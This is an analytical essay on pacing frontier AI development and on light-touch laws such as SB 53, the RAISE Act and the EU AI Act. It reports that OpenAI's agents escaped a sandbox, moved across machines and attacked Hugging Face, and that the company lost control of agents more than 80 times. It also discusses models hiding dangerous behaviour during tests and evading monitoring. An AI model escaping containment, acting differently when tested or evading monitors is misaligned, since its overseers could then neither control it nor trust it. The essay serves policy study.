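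On November 30, the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI said in an essay that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. It asked other frontier companies to make the same commitment but set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

Companies other than Anthropic can also set an example. OpenAI published internal data on its models' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

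The same data showed that OpenAI already had an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross shared perplexity limits until they can understand and monitor AI better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that this would help, although companies could game the measure. OpenAI offered to slow down together with its rivals, which is different from matching Anthropic's delay. Anthropic announced its delay only a few days ago, so a rival might still match it.

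### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see pretraining begin. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) worried that Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and be calling the usual gap before the next one a pause.

There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. But the prospectus does not show how long the company would otherwise have waited.

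Anthropic also decides when the delay ends and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. According to WPXI, Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. Anthropic will judge that progress itself. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". METR's researchers might be able to check both promises from inside the company, but Anthropic has not said that anyone will.

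Rivals, like the public, have difficulty telling whether a company has slowed down. The New Indian Express compares pacing to the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Similarly, a data center training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing implies that rivals have little reason to reciprocate a delay that nobody can observe.

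### Does being at the frontier help or hurt?

Critics also argue that Anthropic speeds up its competitors by staying at the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American companies closely. For instance, followers can train on a leading model's answers or copy methods that the leader has shown to work.

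Restraint can also affect rivals by leaving them less to copy. If the leaders slow down, followers may slow down too, whether or not they care about safety. But this argument mostly concerns American companies slowing down together. If Anthropic slows down alone, followers can still learn from OpenAI and Google. In Gan's model, a lone slowdown achieves only 27 percent of what a common rule would.

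Anthropic's defenders reply that the company needs to be at the frontier to do relevant safety research and to influence others. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60 percent if someone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of developing it first, staying in the race raises the overall chance from 60 to 70 percent. That is a strong reason to stay, unless Anthropic's presence speeds up the race enough to lower both chances by more than 10 points.

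With the same numbers, a short delay looks much better than quitting. Suppose the delay cuts Anthropic's chance of arriving first from 50 to 45 percent. The overall chance of a good outcome then falls by only 1 percentage point. Extra safety work during the delay would offset that if it raised Anthropic's own chance of success from 80 to a little over 82 percent. Amodei also concedes that a company can lead a race to the top from behind, though less effectively. The need for influence is therefore a poor argument against a delay of a few weeks.

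### Why a delay is harder to copy

A rival can erase Anthropic's recruiting advantage by adopting a safety framework or admitting evaluators, without slowing its model development. It gets credit quickly because outsiders can see that it has published a document or named an assessor. They can't see as easily how much access the assessor has, and OpenAI's version of outside evaluation fell short on access.

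A delay gives rivals the opposite incentive. If Anthropic delays its work by six weeks, a rival that keeps working gains six weeks on it and would lose that gain by copying the delay. Recruits and journalists may admire the rival for slowing down, but it would have to value their admiration more than the lead.

Anthropic's example could still make it easier to pass a law that slows everyone, by giving legislators a tested practice to build on. Karnofsky hopes early company commitments will do this, and Amodei presents Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait as first steps toward the legislation he wants. Embedded evaluators offer a modest precedent. The White House Accord included independent evaluation 17 days after Amodei's September essay, but it did not specify how much access evaluators should get or who should control their findings.

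## What do light legal requirements change?

A law can apply to companies that would never copy a careful rival's safety practices, and a company can't amend it when it becomes inconvenient. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Most of the duties in these rules concern disclosure, and none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

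### The rules in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

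A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write further rules. But the final version is weaker than the original in some ways, including its penalties.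 According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign it at the time, so it must show compliance another way.

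| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, summarize internal risks | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure models against theft |
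| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | In force and enforceable |

### Which duties limit what a company does?

SB 53 imposes a few duties that do not depend on a company's own policy. A developer must report certain incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. These duties limit a developer's conduct but do not limit how dangerous its models may be.

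Most of the rest depends on what the company chooses to write. The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as how the company protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside assessors. But the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, as a California State Assembly analysis points out. A company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the bill doesn't require it to let assessors see any given model or to act on what they find. The description is binding only because SB 53 also requires the company to follow its framework.

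One clause of the RAISE Act forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly identifies the company, its offices, its major owners and three people to contact. The clause does not let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, as a licensing rule could.

The EU goes further because its AI Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must set some and explain them to regulators. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state.

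### Raising the least careful company

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If so, the law should change little at those companies. Most of the benefit would come from companies that had no safety framework, had one without much detail, or would otherwise have dropped theirs. The California legislature gave a similar reason for acting, finding that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough.

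The revenue threshold leaves a gap. A well-funded company with little revenue could train one of the largest models in the world and have to publish only basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid false statements, but it would not need a safety framework. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, then switched to California's revenue test in the amendments.

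The penalties are also small compared with the value of speed. In Gan's model, a month's delay costs a racing company 2.75 percent of its expected value. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $2.75 billion, or 2,750 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A company that saw the fine as the only cost of breaking the law would not delay a model by even an hour to avoid it. The EU's maximum penalty rises with annual revenue and is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

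Companies have other reasons to obey a law. If a court found that a company had broken its own safety policy, the finding could alarm customers, investors and recruits far more than the fine would. In the earlier payoff table, this would increase *R*, the loss a company suffers from breaking a public promise, but not for a company that had promised very little.

### What do governments learn?

Disclosure could reduce risk by showing officials and the public that a danger exists while there is still time to act. But the companies' tests may not reveal the worst dangers, because a sufficiently capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Incident reports help only if something goes wrong that is serious enough to notice but not so serious that a report comes too late.

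The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was close to an ideal warning of this kind, but SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. Their attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

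Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the attack did not meet the harm-based definitions of a critical safety incident. Another category of incident requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state could therefore argue that OpenAI had a duty to report, although it would have to show that the models had used deception as well as technical skill.

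OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. At that point OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none or may not have disclosed them, and the law gives outsiders no way to tell which.

The 15 days to report an incident also start only when the developer discovers it. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for monitoring. A company that monitors its models poorly will find and report fewer incidents, so the state may learn the least about the companies that most need scrutiny.

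The public learns even less, because incident reports to the state are exempt from California's public-records law and the first official summary, with anonymized totals, is not due until January 2027. After almost a year of SB 53, outsiders do not know how many incidents companies have reported.

New York's definition of a critical safety incident is the same as California's, so a faster deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack. But New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements, which might let it require reports of near misses without a new law. The EU's Code already comes closer to requiring such reports, because its signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of them.

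### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can tell the authorities what a company's own documents leave out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

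In court, the employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues.

Employees outside the safety team have less protection, but SB 53 helps them indirectly. California already protected workers who report breaches of the law, and SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its own framework. An engineer who reports a developer for doing so is now reporting a breach of the law.

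SB 53's whistleblower protections may be its most useful part relative to the burden they impose. They do not rely on the company to recognize or admit a problem, and a company that treats its staff well loses nothing. However, they do not cover talking to journalists, and a worker has to know about a danger before reporting it. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

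California responded to the Hugging Face attack mainly with laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

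On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the complaint cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair-competition claims can rest on violations of other laws, so the suit might still rely on SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that, weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that SB 53's reporting system had not made public.

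Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

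OpenAI's behavior has changed since July, but it is hard to credit SB 53, because an embarrassing public failure would have pushed the company in that direction without any statute. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which the company had opposed a year earlier, to cover monitoring during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026). Goryachev's source for the company's reasoning is OpenAI's own account of the July escape.

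The case also shows why a state needs officials who understand the technology. Bonta says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so state officials will need to know what to ask for next. He had already planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025).

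States are also trying to increase the supply of auditors. In 2026 Illinois passed the first law requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). In September California set rules for who may audit AI, without requiring anyone to get an audit. Its auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgment, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registration becomes mandatory only in 2029, although Governor Gavin Newsom has since brought some other deadlines forward by about a year. This timeline is slow for a field in which leading companies are months apart, but if a later law required audits, there would be auditors to carry them out.

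### Can a state hold a company to its own policy?

SB 53 is supposed to turn companies' safety promises into legal duties, but an early dispute shows how hard this can be. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

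OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". According to Fortune, OpenAI considered the extra safeguards necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published its framework. Without SB 53 the complaint would have been only a criticism, but now the state could take the matter to court. However, only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, and he would have to persuade a judge that an ambiguous sentence in the framework had the stricter meaning. If the company can decide what its own rule means when it releases a model, the rule does little to restrain the release.

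Anthropic, by contrast, wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 instead of simply submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, loss of control and the protection of models from theft. Anthropic explains in the Responsible Scaling Policy that it wants to keep that policy focused on its most important measures and address differing legal requirements in other documents.

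It is reasonable for Anthropic to keep its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, since each law has different requirements. This may also let Anthropic set ambitious goals in the policy without risking a fine for missing them. But the promises people care about most may then be in the document the state can't enforce. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy without violating its duty to follow its framework.

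A court might not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description. SB 53 also bans developers from making misleading statements, in any document, about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

SB 53 would have let Anthropic drop its promise to pause even if the promise had been in a single binding document. The law lets a company change its framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can punish a company for breaking a promise, but not for withdrawing the promise first. Anthropic did publish its reasons when it dropped the promise in February 2026. Its voluntary policy was stricter on this point in 2023, because it required the company to publish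 a change before acting on it. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

### Does the law reward vague policies?

If a company is liable only for what it promises, it has a reason to promise less. Suppose a company's framework could promise either that outside experts will test every new model for at least four weeks before release, or that they will test models "where appropriate". The company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will break the first promise at some point, and expects that doing so would lead to a $1 million fine and another $50 million in legal fees and lost business. The first promise therefore has an expected cost of $5.1 million, while the second costs almost nothing because nobody could prove a breach.

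With these invented numbers, the fine accounts for only $0.1 million of the $5.1 million expected cost, so the low cap in SB 53 does not remove the problem. Raising the cap would make companies keep precise promises more faithfully, but it would worsen the problem by discouraging companies from making them. With a fine of $500 million, the precise sentence would have an expected cost of $55 million, while the vague one would still cost almost nothing.

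It is too early to know how much this has happened. OpenAI's ambiguous wording helped it answer the Midas Project, but the law can't have caused the ambiguity, because OpenAI published that framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic's removal of its pause fits the objection better, because it came less than two months after the law took effect. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change and had already put its legal commitments in a separate document. A fairer test would compare what many companies promised before and after the law, while allowing for the other pressures on them in 2026.

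Supporters of regulation can reply that if the law required four weeks of outside testing from every company, a careful company would lose no time to its rivals, and no company could avoid the testing by writing a vaguer policy. This would most help a company like the one in the earlier table, which wants to be careful but fears being the only one.

SB 53 imposes that kind of uniform duty on publication. Every large developer has to address the same ten subjects, so none can avoid criticism by staying silent about the models it uses internally, for example. But the law does not require developers to adopt the same safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, J.B. Branch complained that frontier developers still largely decide for themselves how to evaluate models and what thresholds justify releasing them (Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*).

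The other laws allow somewhat less vagueness. The EU's Code specifies much of what a framework must contain, including the criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" gives its Attorney General grounds to challenge a framework that says only "where appropriate", and the new office could explain by regulation how much detail is enough. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53 every year from 2027, but its task is to recommend updates to the definitions of who and what the law covers. California would need another law to set a minimum standard for the safeguards themselves.

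## Do weak rules lead to stronger ones or take their place?

Passing SB 53 may have made a stricter law more likely or less likely, and that effect could matter more than SB 53's own requirements. In the hypothetical example at the start, a disclosure law that cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points was worth passing only if the chance of a common rule afterward stayed above 28 percent.

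The stronger the partial measure, the less displacement matters. In that example, the overall risk was 15.2 percent if legislators passed nothing. A partial law that cut the risk to 15 percent by itself would be worth passing even if it ended any chance of a common rule.

### How a first rule can help the next one

Officials can't limit AI development unless they can find out who is training large models and whether a company is complying. Light rules can give them some of that ability. New York's new office will have staff who work on frontier AI full time. Incident reports can give legislators specific failures to respond to. Audit requirements also create auditing firms that have a financial reason to support a stricter law.

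A first law also gives other legislatures a text to copy and improve. New York built on California's rules, and Illinois went further by requiring yearly outside audits, beginning in 2028.

Companies that already obey a rule have less reason to fight a wider version of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both helped negotiate the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for the idea that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts. OpenAI has also asked California to extend SB 53, which it once opposed.

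This sequence fits the stepping-stone account, but it doesn't prove that each law caused the next, since growing alarm about AI could have produced all of them. Although the laws have moved from disclosure toward audits, none comes close to limiting the speed of AI development. They show only that a light rule can precede a somewhat heavier one, and advocates of a common rule need to show much more.

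In other states, AI rules were weakened or failed to pass. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on giving notice. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had yet ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a bill much like SB 53 cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, won a primary against a sitting state senator four months later and plans to reintroduce the bill.

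### How a weak rule can get in the way

A weak rule can leave people feeling that the government has dealt with the problem. American opinion shows little sign of this so far. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an early 2026 survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. SB 53 was already law by then, but most of those people had probably never heard of it, so the survey is weak evidence of how they would react to a well-known law.

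Advocates also have limited time and money. An organization that spends a year negotiating a disclosure bill can't spend that year campaigning for a treaty. Groups that only endorse a bill give up much less, particularly when no stricter bill is competing with it.

Weak measures may also make continued development look respectable, which critics call safety-washing. Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt, made this criticism soon after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. They said many people in AI safety privately thought all progress toward AGI should stop, but publicly promoted scaling policies because a halt seemed infeasible. Politicians and investors who heard only the public position then treated those who wanted a halt as fringe. Leahy and Gabe complained that Amodei had used the policy to make a moratorium look extreme.

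One reader replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that they want $20. This is a good answer to the accusation of dishonesty, but politicians may still conclude that the weaker measure is enough, especially if its supporters rarely say that it isn't.

Later events partly support both sides. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, much as the critics had feared. But more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies then asked for the option to slow down, so years of working under scaling policies had not convinced them that scaling was safe.

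### Does agreeing to a little lead to agreeing to more?

Psychologists have studied a small-scale version of the stepping-stone argument, known as the foot-in-the-door effect. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked California homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front yards. Of those asked with no earlier request, 17 percent agreed, compared with 76 percent of those who had already accepted a small sign about safe driving.

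Later studies found much smaller effects. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) combined the results available by then and found a weak average effect. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or found that the first request made people less willing to accept the second. *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) concluded that several processes are involved, some making people more willing to accept the second request and others making them less willing. For example, doing a favor can make people see themselves as helpful, but it can also make them feel that they have done their share.

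Homeowners are also a poor model for a legislature, where lobbyists organize against the next request and an election can replace the people who granted the first. Experiments on climate policy are closer to the question. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a milder policy, enrolling households in green energy by default. When the researchers told people how little the milder policy would achieve, the drop disappeared, and people still supported the milder policy.

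If AI policy works the same way, supporters of a disclosure law can make it less likely to take the place of stronger rules by being frank about how little it does. The three lawmakers behind the state frontier laws did this in September when they said only coordinated pacing was likely to prevent a catastrophe.

### Self-regulation as a way to avoid law

An industry may adopt a weak measure because it hopes to avoid a strong one. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), the public must put effort into organizing before it can get a law, and companies can improve voluntarily so that this effort is no longer worthwhile.

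Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 4, for a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily do something worth slightly more than 6, the public is better off accepting it and the companies avoid the stricter law, so neither side loses. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies cut their toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that companies acted partly because of the threat of regulation.

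The result depends on the public knowing what the voluntary program is worth. If people believe it is worth 6 when it is worth 2, they give up a gain of 6 for a gain of 2. That mistake is easy to make with frontier AI because a company's safeguards are hard for outsiders to judge, and the company can withdraw them after the campaign has disbanded.

People seem willing to accept modest voluntary programs in place of laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups were less inclined to seek strict regulation after learning about such programs, especially when every company in the industry had joined. This suggests that a pledge six leading AI companies sign together is more likely to displace a law than Anthropic's policy, which covers only one company.

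### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with a program called Responsible Care, which its trade association made a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the program's early years, no outside party checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel members for ignoring them.

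*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined. King and Lenox thought the lack of penalties had let companies benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work.

The program did better on accidents. A 2013 study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut accidents at plants by about two thirds, while their companion study found that it increased pollution. One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the damage from pollution falls on the neighbors. AI companies have a similar reason to prevent failures that hurt their customers and themselves, but a weaker reason to reduce risks to everyone else.

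Responsible Care did not stop Congress from ordering new rules on preventing chemical accidents in 1990. Congress had already required plants to report their toxic emissions in 1986, before the program began in the United States, and that law allowed King and Lenox to show that the voluntary program was failing. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can prepare for stronger rules, but disclosure worked here because the law made every plant report comparable numbers. SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe their own methods, and nobody can rank those descriptions in the same way.

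### The nuclear industry's institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is a more encouraging precedent. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company running a nuclear plant joined. Its inspectors visit and grade each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the other companies' chief executives, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

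Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the utilities believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Plants became much more reliable in the years after the institute was founded. It is hard to tell how much of this the institute caused, since every company joined it and federal regulators tightened their own rules at the same time.

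Rees gives much of the credit to the government regulator backing the institute. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute pressed managers for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. Peer pressure worked much better once the company risked losing the right to operate. The institute pressed the utility's board for change, and the company's top executives left.

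The institute's voluntary training program also took the place of a binding rule for several years. Congress told the commission in 1982 to set training requirements for plant staff, but the commission decided to rely on the institute's program instead. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough, and the commission issued a binding rule in 1993. The program delayed the rule, but it also gave the commission a tested system to include in it.

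AI companies are hostages of each other to some extent, since an accident at one could bring restrictions on all. But they compete for the same customers and for the lead, whereas most nuclear utilities had a local monopoly and so lost little by sharing what they knew or shutting down a reactor for repairs. The United States also has no regulator that licenses AI models and can revoke those licenses.

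### The test ban that moved testing underground

In the 1950s and early 1960s, nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and the public wanted them to end. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a complete ban but could not agree on how many inspections were needed to detect underground tests. In August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

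The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did not slow the arms race. The United States carried out about two thirds of its more than 1,000 nuclear tests after signing. America's military chiefs had made an active underground testing program a condition of their support, so the treaty came with a political commitment to keep testing.

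The 1963 partial test ban treaty also removed the fallout that had frightened people into demanding a ban. Countries did not sign a comprehensive treaty until 1996, 33 years later, and it has never entered into force, although nearly all testing has stopped. The partial treaty may still have helped, because it committed its members to keep seeking a full ban.

A rule that covers AI models only when they are publicly released could similarly prevent the failures that the public sees while companies went on developing stronger models internally. SB 53 reduces this problem slightly by requiring companies to send California summaries of the risks from internal use.

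The failed talks over inspections also show why verification matters. Embedded evaluators or data center monitoring could make a real common rule more feasible, even if they did not slow AI development at first.

### After the incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 tested both accounts. That summer, AI companies disclosed serious incidents involving their agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, and public concern rose sharply. On September 29, the White House announced its voluntary accord, and one senator's objection stopped a bill for mandatory reviews the same day.

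That coincidence looks like a weak rule taking the place of a stronger one, and some critics read it that way. The AI critic Gary Marcus summarized the Accord as "We agree not to be regulated", according to Nautilus. But a single senator can block the Senate's fastest route for passing a bill, so one objection is little evidence of how much support the bill had. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, but sets no date.

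Proposals for regulation became stronger and attracted more interest after the Accord, which suggests that it had not satisfied the demand for regulation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI safety caucus, whose leaders plan to help write bills and to investigate AI incidents. Business leaders in the Leadership Now Project asked for mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt catastrophically risky models.

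This is evidence against the idea that the Accord quickly took the place of stronger rules, but it is not strong evidence that the Accord was a step toward them. The incidents and the election can explain the new demand on their own. The Accord was also unusually easy to dismiss, because it had no penalties and reports of misbehaving agents were still appearing. A more convincing voluntary program might have reduced the pressure on Congress more.

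Demand for regulation has not yet produced a federal statute either. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which they later split into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The separate FRONTIER Act, which contains the rules on catastrophic risk, had not yet had a hearing. It will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

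### A federal ceiling or a federal floor?

The FRONTIER Act would be a much stronger law than California's SB 53. The table compares SB 53 with the text of the bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
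| Standards for the framework | None beyond the list of subjects | Minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department |
| Outside checks | The company describes its approach | A yearly audit, plus continuing review by a licensed assessor for the largest developers |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Not reportable on that ground alone | Reportable |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders lasting up to 90 days, renewable |
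| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |

This bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. It would also cover most well-funded companies whose low revenue exempts them from SB 53's main duties.

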